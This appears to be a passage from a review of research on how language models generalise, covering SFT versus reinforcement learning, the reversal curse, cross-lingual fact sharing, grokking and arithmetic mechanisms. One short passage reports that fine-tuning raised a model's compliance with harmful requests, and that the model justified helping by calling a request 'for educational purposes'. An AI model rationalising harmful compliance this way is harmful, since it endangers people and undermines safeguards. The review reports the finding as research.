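The content of the solutions also mattered. Training on short human-written solutions to the same problems, which often skipped steps, lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training on 20,000 Countdown puzzles with long chains of thought instead raised it to 43.8%, and raised AIME from 14.7% to 41.7%. Training on mathematics problems with the chain of thought removed raised AIME only to 17.0%. The researchers infer that habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake can transfer from a simple game. This is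 plausible, but the game can't have taught the model the geometry or number theory that AIME requires. As with logic puzzles, training on Countdown probably drew out mathematical ability that the model already had.

Results with weaker models support this reading. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters but was much worse at mathematics to begin with, and training on Countdown raised its AIME score only from 1.7% to 2.3%. Qwen3-1.7B-Base got slightly worse on MATH-500 even after eight epochs of training on long mathematical solutions. It had learned to imitate the look of careful reasoning without being able to use it. Its responses to GPQA questions averaged 28,200 tokens, and on one problem it wrote dozens of times that it would check 17, 53 and 71, until it ran out of space.

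Longer training did not restore everything. An 8-billion-parameter Granite model improved from 7.8% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench but fell from 55.2% to 42.3% on IFEval. Qwen3-14B-Base also became less safe. It fully carried out 20.0% of 300 harmful requests before training and 53.7% after, but only 23.3% when trained on the same problems without the chains of thought. After training on the long solutions, models often justified helping, for example by concluding that a request was "for educational purposes".

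### Giving SFT as many attempts to learn from

Reinforcement learning usually draws on several attempts by the model at each problem, while SFT often uses a single solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference explains the gap in generalisation. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, with eight attempts per problem. The model's average score rose from 42.7% to 50.9% in mathematics, and from 33.8% to 43.8% on twelve general reasoning benchmarks.

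The SFT data consisted of solutions to the same problems from two models, the stronger Qwen3-14B and the model just trained by reinforcement learning. With one correct solution per problem, SFT did about as well as reinforcement learning in mathematics and worse in general reasoning. Training on solutions from the reinforcement-trained model transferred better than training on those from Qwen3-14B, and a mixture with 70% from the reinforcement-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B did better than either alone.

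They then increased the number of solutions:

| What SFT matched | Training solutions | General reasoning compared with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | About 15,000 | Clearly worse |
| Number of correct attempts | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| Number of all attempts | About 138,000 | About equal |
| Number of all attempts, with 10% of solutions from Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | Better |

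The last two rows include about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers. Imitating them surprisingly helped, and Hou and colleagues suggest this is because failed attempts still contain many correct steps. They also had a language model label the methods used in the solutions and found 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger sets of solutions covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those sets used the rare methods more often on other tasks. More solutions normally also mean more training, which Ren and colleagues found helps by itself, but a further experiment designed to rule out the effect of extra computing supported the same conclusion.

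Part of the original gap was due to answer format, however. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, but it scored 34.8% when Ren and colleagues tested it with their own prompts. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning raised the score from 9.2% to 45.7%, while SFT on one solution per problem from Qwen3-14B lowered it to 1.1%, far below chance. This test alone accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the two trained models' averages over the twelve benchmarks. So adding solutions may help partly by teaching the model to give readable answers more reliably.

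The model that Hou and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning also generated 90% of their best SFT data. This limits the practical case for SFT, but it makes the experiment more useful for finding the cause of transfer. If SFT can reproduce the transfer by imitating enough of the right text, then the reward formula matters less than what the model trains on. Reinforcement learning has the advantage of producing many varied solutions in a style close to the model's own.

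### Keeping abilities and gaining new ones

SFT does not always memorise, since in all three of these challenges SFT models transferred well once they had suitable data or enough training. But "generalises" covers both keeping old abilities and gaining new ones, and the two methods may differ more in how well they preserve old abilities than in how well they teach new ones.

Ren and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO on the same problems, for the same number of updates. The GRPO model beat the base model on all nine benchmarks, none of which tested safety. But it gained much less than the SFT model did, reaching 19.7% on AIME compared with 66.0% for the SFT model. The SFT model was trained on a stronger teacher's solutions, some of which the base model would almost never have written. The comparison isn't a fair ranking of the methods, because Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% on AIME using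 reinforcement learning from the same base model.

Reinforcement learning seems the safer choice when a developer wants to add a skill and leave the rest of a model alone. SFT can add more when a good teacher is available, but it is more likely to damage other abilities, especially if training is short or the solutions are poor. The evidence on whether models keep their other abilities is weaker than it looks, because most of these experiments began with models that had only been pretrained. Those models had little training in following instructions, so those experiments can't show how much of that training either method would undo.

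The same distinction helps explain why *Breaking Barriers* reached a more pessimistic conclusion about reinforcement learning than Huan and colleagues did. The small model in its controlled experiment could already write long chains of thought, while Huan and colleagues' model, though nearly ten times as large, had not yet learned to. The larger model also started with very low scores on ACPBench and CoQA, so it could improve a lot just by answering in a readable form.

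The results also depend on which outside subjects are tested. *Breaking Barriers* counted medicine, law and finance as outside subjects, while most of Huan and colleagues' "other reasoning" was science, programming and planning. Scores on their one medical test, HeadQA, rose by only 2.6 points after reinforcement learning, compared with 10.9 in programming and 15.1 in science. The two studies therefore roughly agree that training on mathematics can help with programming but does little for medical questions.

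## Is something learned in one form available in another?

A network that can solve both 47 + 38 = ? and 47 + ? = 85 may have learned one integrated skill or two separate ones. Facts such as who composed a piece of music allow a cleaner test, because a model can't calculate them. If it has learned such a fact in only one form, it must transfer that knowledge to answer correctly in the other.

### The reversal curse

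Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned language models on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Some facts always began with the name and others with the description, and each came in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. The researchers then asked new questions in both orders. The largest model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows:

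| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. Given a description, GPT-3 assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data, so the answer format doesn't explain the zeros. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Adding more facts didn't help, nor did including other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders.

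Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named correctly, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker because the researchers tested the second direction only on pairs that GPT-4 had got right in the first, so some drop was likely. GPT-4's developers may also have trained it not to discuss private individuals. But several Llama models without such training showed the same imbalance.

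### Why the reverse direction is missing

GPT-3 and most other language models read from left to right. Their loss depends on the probability they give to each token *xᵢ* after the tokens before it:

*p(x₁, …, xₙ)* = *p(x₁)* · *p(x₂ | x₁)* · … · *p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)*

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this makes the training signal one-directional. The sentence "A is B" trains the model to predict B from A, and gives it no practice at predicting A from B. In principle the second probability follows from the first by Bayes' rule:

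*p(A | B)* = *p(B | A) p(A)* / Σ *p(B | A′) p(A′)*

The sum runs over every name *A′* that the model has learned. To use the rule, the model would have to go through all those names before producing the first word of its answer, and nothing in its training requires that.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training on a fact in only one direction leaves the parameters that would store the other direction at zero. The right answer to the reversed question therefore scores no higher than any wrong one, which matches the probabilities that Berglund and colleagues measured in GPT-3.

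Changing the training objective helps, as we would expect if the objective is the cause. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, got about 80% of one set of reversed questions right, while Llama got none. Adding more ordinary text is a less reliable fix. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue that most facts are rare, so even trillions of tokens may contain a fact in only one order. They trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models became much better at reversed questions.

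A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may still have stored the fact twice. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained two kinds of model to restore hidden words in facts about invented celebrities. The models answered 86.4% and 45.0% of reversed questions correctly. Both scored 0% when the researchers never hid the name during training, so the models had to practise producing the name before they could answer with it. Inside the networks, the activity for a fact and for its reverse remained far apart, and a linear test found no consistent step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored each fact as two separate entries, although they couldn't rule out a more complicated link.

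### Facts in the prompt and facts in the parameters

A model that fails on reversed facts after fine-tuning can usually reverse the same facts when they are in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of learning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the model by which of four names it gave the highest probability, so guessing would give 25%. The model answered almost every reversed question correctly when all of Berglund and colleagues' training sentences were in its prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning on them.

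A missing fact alone can't explain a score that far below 25%. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had been trained to produce at the end of a sentence, whatever the question. Training had therefore biased the model against the right answers, so this test can't show how well it would have answered without that bias. The probabilities from GPT-3 are better evidence that the reverse link was absent.

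Transformers probably use facts in the prompt more flexibly because they can attend to any earlier word. When a question mentions *Abyssal Melodies*, the network can find the sentence containing that title and copy the name beside it. If the fact is stored only in the parameters, the network has no sentence to search and must retrieve the fact from whatever cue the question provides.

The prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in other tests by Lampinen and colleagues. One test used comparisons of nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". A richer test used 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties, but replaced the words with invented ones. In that test, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may also have learned that eagles have wings, which gives it a second way to conclude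 that eagles are birds. So a fact may be easier to use in a new form when the model has also learned related facts. Neither method did well when the training data gave only one fact about a category and the test required inferring everything that followed from it.

Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a model read the training sentences in its prompt and write out reversals and other consequences, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on this expanded data often worked better than leaving the facts in the prompt. Like training on reversed text, this method gives the model practice in the second form, so it works only for the forms that someone thought to generate. The study covered one model, but other researchers had already reported that several others failed after fine-tuning and succeeded when the facts were in the prompt.

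### How much is an exposure in another language worth?

Changing the language of a fact alters its form much more than changing the word order. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model gains in one language from reading a fact in another. The researchers invented 2,048 facts, for instance that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and wrote many short documents about each in every language. They mixed these documents into the pretraining text of new bilingual models. They split the facts into 16 groups of 128, one for each pairing of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 appearances in one language with 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in the other. After training, the models answered multiple-choice questions about the facts in both languages.

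For questions in language A, Gaber and colleagues fitted this equation:

*accuracy* = *α* + *β_A N_A* + *β_B N_B* + *error*

*N_A* and *N_B* are the numbers of exposures in the two languages. The slope *β_A* is the accuracy gained per exposure in the language of the question, and *β_B* is the accuracy gained per exposure in the other. Their cross-lingual equivalence score is the ratio of the slopes:

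*CL(B → A)* = 100 × *β_B* / *β_A*

A score of 100% would mean that reading a fact in either language is equally useful, and 0% would mean that reading it in the other language is useless. The published figure for a pair of languages is the average of the scores in the two directions.

Suppose each English exposure raises accuracy on English questions by 0.04 percentage points and each Arabic exposure raises it by 0.002. The Arabic-to-English score is the ratio of the second gain to the first, 5%, so 1,000 Arabic exposures add as much as 50 English ones (2 points). If the English-to-Arabic score is 1%, the pair's score is the average, 3%. A model that gained twice as much from every exposure would have the same score, so the score measures sharing between the languages separately from general ability.

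The main results were:

| Languages and condition | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% |
| Two copies of English, separate tokens | 360 million | −2.6% |
| Two copies of English, separate tokens | 7 billion | −1.5% |
| Two copies of English, 20% of each embedding shared | 360 million | 8.6% |
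| Two copies of English, 50% of each embedding shared | 360 million | 82.7% |

At a transfer rate of 0.9%, seeing a fact a thousand times in one language is worth seeing it about nine times in the other. The bilingual model was still slightly better at predicting English than a model trained only on the English half of its text, so it gained something from the Arabic, though evidently not the facts. Two remedies that other researchers had proposed barely helped. Swapping some words for their translations raised the rate to 2.2%, and a training signal that made the model's internal activity more similar for matching passages raised it to 2.5%.

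Arabic and English differ in script, grammar and much else, so Gaber and colleagues made a second copy of English to find out which difference matters. The copy has the same words and grammar, but every token has a different number. For example, "bicycle" might be token 500 in one copy and token 66,036 in the other, and the model has no sign that they are the same word. The scores were slightly below zero, which the researchers attributed to noise, and they stayed at about zero even when both copies contained the same ordinary text. Separate tokens alone are therefore enough to stop facts learned in one copy from being available in the other.

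The last two rows of the table concern embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent tokens. Gaber and colleagues forced matching tokens in the two copies to share part of their embeddings. Sharing a fifth helped little, but sharing half was nearly enough, so there is a sharp threshold between the two. Sharing the entire embedding brought the score close to 100%.

They then applied the idea to Arabic by replacing each Arabic word with an English equivalent from a dictionary while keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. This raised the score from 0.9% to 12.6% in the small model and from 5.9% to 12.5% in the large one. For Russian, the score rose from 1.9% to 23.3%. Shuffling the dictionary brought the Arabic score down to 3.0%, and spelling Arabic in Latin letters gave −0.3%, so the shared tokens also need to have the same meanings.

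Gaber and colleagues' claim that separate tokens are the barrier to sharing knowledge is right for the copies of English but too strong for real languages. Even with a common set of tokens, an exposure in Arabic or English lost about seven-eighths of its value in the other language. Imperfect word-by-word translation and differences in grammar may each account for some of the remaining loss. The exact scores also depend on fitting a straight line to a learning curve that rises quickly and then flattens, which makes the slopes depend heavily on the facts with 1,000 exposures. This effect is too small to explain the difference between 1% and 80%.

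### Eight copies of one language

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, used the same method to make up to eight copies of English. They divided the training text evenly among the copies and counted how many steps a model needed to reach a given loss. In one case, a model with 42 million parameters needed 5.0 times as many steps with eight copies as with one. If the model had learned each copy completely separately, we would expect a ratio near eight, because each copy gets only an eighth of the data.

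Even with more training, models had a higher final loss when the data contained more copies. Howe and Wingate trained models of six sizes, from about 1 million to 1 billion parameters, on 131 billion tokens, far more than developers would normally use for such small models. When random tokens replaced the second copy, the model learned English as efficiently as when it trained on English alone. So the second copy's patterns took up room in the network, even though they were the same as the first copy's.

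Howe and Wingate tried to show the models that the copies correspond by adding translation examples, in which a passage appears in one copy and then in another. The models learned to translate almost perfectly within about 60,000 of the million training steps, but they mostly didn't use this ability to apply what they learned in one copy to another. For most numbers of copies, translation had almost no effect on how well they learned ordinary text. With two copies, the largest model's loss rose as the share of translations increased. Translation clearly helped only with eight copies, and there it had to make up half of the training data.

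Other remedies also worked better with more copies. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters during training, made translation effective with six copies when three-quarters of the data were translations. A training signal that rewarded similar internal activity for the same text recovered about 83% of the lost performance with six copies and 26% with four, but none with two. Howe and Wingate don't have a firm explanation. Perhaps a network has room for two versions of the same text but not for eight, so it gains from merging them only when there are many. If so, bilingual models could be among the hardest cases.

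Howe and Wingate also tested two forms of text within one language. A model with 35 million parameters learned facts about 15,000 invented people from short biographies, from questions and answers, or from both. After training on biographies alone, it recalled 83.8% of the facts when completing a biography. Adding the same facts as questions and answers lowered recall to 18.8%. When the two formats used separate tokens, recall was 51.5%, but a fact learned in one format was then entirely unavailable in the other. Sharing tokens can therefore make two formats interfere with each other instead of helping, at least in a network deliberately filled to capacity, as this one was.

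### Copies that start out identical

Both groups gave matching tokens identical embeddings at the start of training and let them change afterwards. Howe and Wingate found that having several copies then no longer slowed training, as the model reached each level of loss as quickly as a model with one copy. Gaber and colleagues measured a score of 78.6%, or 84.6% when both copies contained the same text, and concluded that pretraining makes matching tokens diverge.

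The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do, because the groups measured different things. Loss is an average over all tokens and depends mostly on grammar and common phrases. A network could share all its grammar and common phrases and still lose a fifth of the value of a rare fact, which would hardly change the average. The two measures differed widely in the ordinary English–Arabic model, whose predictions improved with almost no sharing of facts. The training also differed, as Howe and Wingate used a very low learning rate, which may have kept the embeddings closer to their common starting point.

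The two groups agree that the same network can share its knowledge between copies, largely or completely, if training starts from the right place. Training from an ordinary random start doesn't lead to this result. The failure therefore lies in the solution that training finds, and a larger network of the same design might not avoid it.

### Do the strongest models do this too?

None of these pretraining experiments used a model larger than 7 billion parameters. The English–Arabic score rose from 0.9% at 360 million parameters to 5.9% at 7 billion, but two data points are too few to predict a frontier model's score. Researchers outside the lab that trains such a model can't add invented facts to its pretraining data, so they have to test it on facts it has probably read. The copies of English are also a worst case, since real languages share names, numerals and borrowed words.

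Howe and Wingate cite two studies of whether models can recall the same facts in different languages. Ifergan and colleagues (2024) found that the number of facts models of about 7 billion parameters knew in at least one language was more than three times the number they knew in the average language. Goldman and colleagues (2025) chose facts that appear in only one language's edition of Wikipedia, and found that frontier models answering without a chain of thought consistently failed to recall them in other languages.

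Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same separation within English. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply the answer, either by completing the sentence or by replying to a question put in its place. They then removed the passage and asked four questions, two in the original direction and two reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without a chain of thought they failed to recall 25–33% of them.

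The definitions make this gap look larger. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded at either of two tasks, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly. If a model answered each question correctly for 93% of the facts, and its failures were independent, it would answer all four correctly for only 75%. Comparing obscure facts with popular ones is more informative. Frontier models had encoded obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, but the difference in recall often exceeded 25 percentage points.

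The models also found reversed questions harder than direct ones, although they recognised the right answer equally well for both in multiple-choice versions. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the reverse fact is present but hard to reach. Another possibility is that the models were using the direction they had learned. When "Oasis" is one of four options, a model can go from Oasis to the club where the band first played. A chain of thought may help in the same way, by letting the model write down candidates and check each one, which would amount to applying Bayes' rule to a few names instead of all of them. A chain of thought recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models couldn't recall directly. Both models have since had successors, but the study is good evidence that scale alone had not removed the reversal curse by the time it was done.

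All of this concerns facts, and skills may behave differently. Facts are arbitrary, so a model that doesn't share them between languages has to read each one again in every language. But a model can learn a skill such as addition separately in two languages, given plenty of examples in each, so equal performance in both is no evidence that the skill is shared. Poor sharing of facts also doesn't rule out shared skills, and the transfer between mathematics and programming after RLVR suggests that some skills are shared. Howe and Wingate mention Python and Haskell as two forms of the same thing but did not test them.

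### Using two stored facts at once

Two-hop questions require a model to retrieve one fact and use it to find another. To name the country where the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* was born, a model has to identify the composer and then recall his birthplace. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews a line of work, going back to Press and colleagues (2023), in which models fail such questions despite answering both halves correctly. According to the review, networks often retrieve the intermediate name but don't use it in their later layers. A transformer passes through a fixed number of layers before it produces a word. If it identifies the composer halfway through, but the facts about him are stored in earlier layers, it can't return to those layers before producing the word.

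A chain of thought removes this obstacle. Once the model has written "Uriah Hawthorne", the name is in its input and passes through every layer again. Written reasoning therefore makes the task easier, so tests of two-hop recall have to forbid it.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built an artificial set of facts and tested networks on two-hop questions, which link two facts through an intermediate entity. None of the intermediate entities tested had appeared in a two-hop question during training. A standard transformer and one that runs its layers twice both answered almost none of the questions. Zhang and Chen then designed a network that passes the intermediate entity into the second run as if it were a token the network had just read. Two of its three versions answered almost every question when trained only on the answers. When training covered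 every token, as it does for language models, accuracy rose and then declined. The decline came from the second step, although the network could still recall both facts separately.

Larger models do only a little better. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can follow a link from one person to another and give the second person's birth year. In its main comparison, only transformers with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of pretraining made clear progress, answering about 50% correctly. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. Both studies used models far below frontier scale, so they show that this ability is hard to learn, but not that the strongest models lack it.

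### Which facts support new learning

A model may be able to state a fact and still be unable to build on it. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, call such facts inert, and call facts the model can build on active. To tell the two kinds apart, they took relations that models already know, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label. If Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra", then Paris is a crab. They fine-tuned a model on the labels of some places, without mentioning continents, and tested it on the rest. A model that has learned that Paris is a crab can conclude that Munich is one too only if it uses what it knows about continents.

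Mehri and Schütze expected this to work best where the original knowledge is linearly readable, meaning that a simple classifier can predict it from a weighted sum of the network's activations. For places and continents, they recorded the activations as the network processed a place's name, before any fine-tuning, and fitted a classifier to predict the continent. Across 70 relations, the classifier's accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with success on the new labels in each of eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The model's recall of the original relation had a weaker correlation with that success, at 0.63 to 0.74. After controlling for recall, the number of answers and examples, and how common the names are, the correlation with readability was still 0.70 to 0.82.

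The mistakes follow the same pattern. In 21.5% of errors, the fine-tuned model gave the animal for a continent that the classifier had also ranked highly for that place, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers.

The correlation is less surprising than it looks, because fine-tuning on a few dozen labelled places may amount to fitting a classifier to the network's existing activity, which would make the two measurements nearly the same. Mehri and Schütze measured readability but did not change it, so the experiment doesn't show that making a fact more readable would make it more useful. It does show, for real knowledge in ordinary pretrained models, that a correct answer to a direct question is a poor guide to whether the model can use that fact to learn something new.

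## What inside a network makes a skill shared or separate?

Reading a fact from a network's activity, as Mehri and Schütze did, doesn't show how the network uses it. To tell a general procedure from a large set of special cases, researchers also need to change the activity. If they think they have found the steps behind an answer, they can disable one and check whether the network fails as predicted.

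### From memorised sums to a procedure

The clearest example comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap round after a fixed point. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 is 2, just as four days after Friday is Tuesday. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on such tasks first memorised their examples and only much later, quite suddenly, began to solve unseen ones. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

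In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It soon got every training sum right but still did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

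The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. Modulo 7, the same procedure would solve 5 + 4 like this:

1. Divide a circle into seven steps of 51.4°. The number 5 becomes an angle *α* of 257.1°, and 4 becomes an angle *β* of 205.7°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.22 and −0.97 for *α*, and −0.90 and −0.43 for *β*.
2. Add the angles using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*, and sin(*α* + *β*) = sin *α* cos *β* + cos *α* sin *β*. The results are −0.22 and 0.97, which belong to an angle of 102.9°, or two steps.
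3. Score every possible answer. If an answer has the angle *γ*, its score is cos(*α* + *β* − *γ*), which equals 1 for the right answer and less for any other.
4. Repeat with steps two and three times as large, and add up the scores.

| Answer | Steps of 51.4° | Steps of 102.9° | Steps of 154.3° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
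| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The network relied on five step sizes, which widened the gap between the scores of the right answer and the nearest wrong ones. One step size would be enough for a perfectly precise network, but modulo 113 the smallest step is only 3.2°, so the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one.

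The evidence for this account is unusually strong because Nanda and colleagues tested it by removing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five step sizes from the network's output made its loss much worse. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had only been adding error.

Knowing the procedure also let the researchers measure how far it had developed at each point in training. It formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the loss on unseen sums hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. A network can therefore be developing a general procedure while its test score stays flat. In these experiments, the networks didn't grok without weight decay or something similar, and with enough training sums, the improvement on unseen sums wasn't delayed.

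*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a very different network, an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

Researchers can also miss a procedure because they look for it in the wrong form. Networks grok modular multiplication too, but they seemed to use every frequency, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the pattern becomes clear when each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The network multiplies by adding the exponents, which reduces the problem to modular addition. Failing to find a procedure is therefore much weaker evidence about how a network works than finding one.

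### What a grokked network still cannot do

The unseen sums in these experiments are in-distribution because the researchers chose the training sums at random. Each number from 0 to 112 appeared as the first number in roughly 34 training sums and as the second in roughly 34. The network's success shows that it can handle new pairs of familiar numbers. It doesn't show whether a network can apply a rule to something it knows but has never used with that rule.

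Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested this with invented facts. Their network learned 40,000 one-step facts, along with many two-step facts that followed from them, like the answers to the two-hop questions about composers. The researchers left 5% of the one-step facts out of the two-step training examples, so the network learned those facts but had no practice at combining them.

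The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point, it could answer at most 9% of new two-step questions about the 95% of facts that had not been set aside. After about 50 times as much training, it could answer nearly all of them. It still scored zero on questions built from the other 5% of facts after 2 million steps.

The result was different for comparison, where the network learned attributes of entities, such as their ages, and had to identify which of two was older. After grokking, it could also compare entities whose ages it had never used in a comparison.

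To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues replaced the activity at one point in the network with activity from a different question and checked whether the answer changed. In two-step questions, the network can't go back to its lower layers for the second fact, so it needs another copy higher up. Training favours making that copy only if the fact appears as the second step in some example. In comparisons, the network retrieves both facts in parallel in the lower layers, so one copy of each is enough.

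The network had thus learned a general rule for combining facts, but could apply it only to facts stored in the right place. A version whose layers share parameters did better on the facts the researchers had set aside, which supports this explanation.

The number of stored copies may also explain why the general method eventually replaces memorisation. One experiment used 7.2 two-step training examples for each one-step fact, so a network that memorised everything would have to store about 314,000 facts. The general method needs at most two copies of each one-step fact, or 80,000. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less. As expected on this account, networks grokked faster when the ratio of two-step to one-step facts was higher, while the total amount of data made little difference. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats grokking on modular addition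 as a competition between two circuits (sets of parts that together carry out a task), one that memorises and one that generalises.

A later study, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), reports that networks follow the same reasoning path on familiar data before and after grokking, and that a network can grok without using a generalising circuit. The study used a transformer that shares parameters between layers, so its results don't directly contradict those from the standard design. But they mean that a sudden rise in test accuracy isn't enough to show that a network has found a general procedure.

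### Arithmetic as many rules of thumb

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and their methods are messier. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* describes these methods as a "bag of heuristics", based on tests of four models, mainly Llama3-8B, with short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". About 200 neurons in each of Llama3-8B's later layers, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic performance.

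One of these neurons responds strongly when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose another neuron raises the scores of even numbers. If the correct answer is 158, both neurons raise its score, but only the first raises the score of 157. With enough such rules, the correct answer gets the highest score even though no single neuron has calculated it.

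The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into patterns of this kind, then switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other sums fell by less. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons in each layer reduced accuracy to almost zero. The model's developers published copies from many stages of its training, and across these copies the rules built up gradually, with no sign of the switch from one method to another that occurs in grokking.

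The sums that Llama3-8B got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than those it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer less support. The errors therefore didn't come from a shortage of rules. A skill built from such rules can fail on one sum and succeed on a similar one. Reliance on these rules is also consistent with the failures on longer numbers, since a rule for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a six-digit sum.

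The contrast with the modular addition network is only partial, because a rule that favours even numbers is also a wave that repeats every two numbers, and other researchers have found such wave-like features in language models doing addition. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* argues that these features are only part of the mechanism. But people chose which patterns to look for, and the multiplication example shows that a procedure can look disorderly in the wrong form. Llama3-8B also receives each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it can't simply work through the digits column by column. A model that receives separate digits might learn a different method.

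The study also offers evidence on whether addition and subtraction are separate skills. About 45% of the neurons important for each of the four basic operations were unique to that operation, and the rest served at least one other.

### Boards and planets

A world model is an internal representation of whatever produces the data, such as the board position behind a list of moves. Several groups have trained networks on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. They then recovered the board position from the networks' activity, using a simple classifier called a probe. The networks had never received a picture of the board, so they must have kept track of more than which move usually follows which. But a successful probe doesn't show that a network would use the position in a new task.

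In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuning networks on a small number of examples. Two different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so a network that bases its answer on the position should give both the same label, even if it has seen neither before.

A transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70 on this test, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An identical transformer without the pretraining scored 0.71. Pretraining helped some other kinds of network, including one whose score rose from 0.23 to 0.63, but none came close to 1.

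The errors reflected a tendency to treat two positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. A network fine-tuned to write out the board often produced one with some wrong squares but exactly the right legal moves. This simplification is reasonable because the original training rewarded only predicting moves. It needn't contradict the probe results, because a network can represent the whole board and still rely on something simpler when it learns a new task.

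Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on planetary orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, and it learned to predict orbits almost perfectly. Newton's law gives the gravitational force behind those orbits as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict this force. Its predictions for our own solar system were poor, even though it had received 1% of the true forces as examples. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. All were nonsensical, and some didn't include the distance at all.

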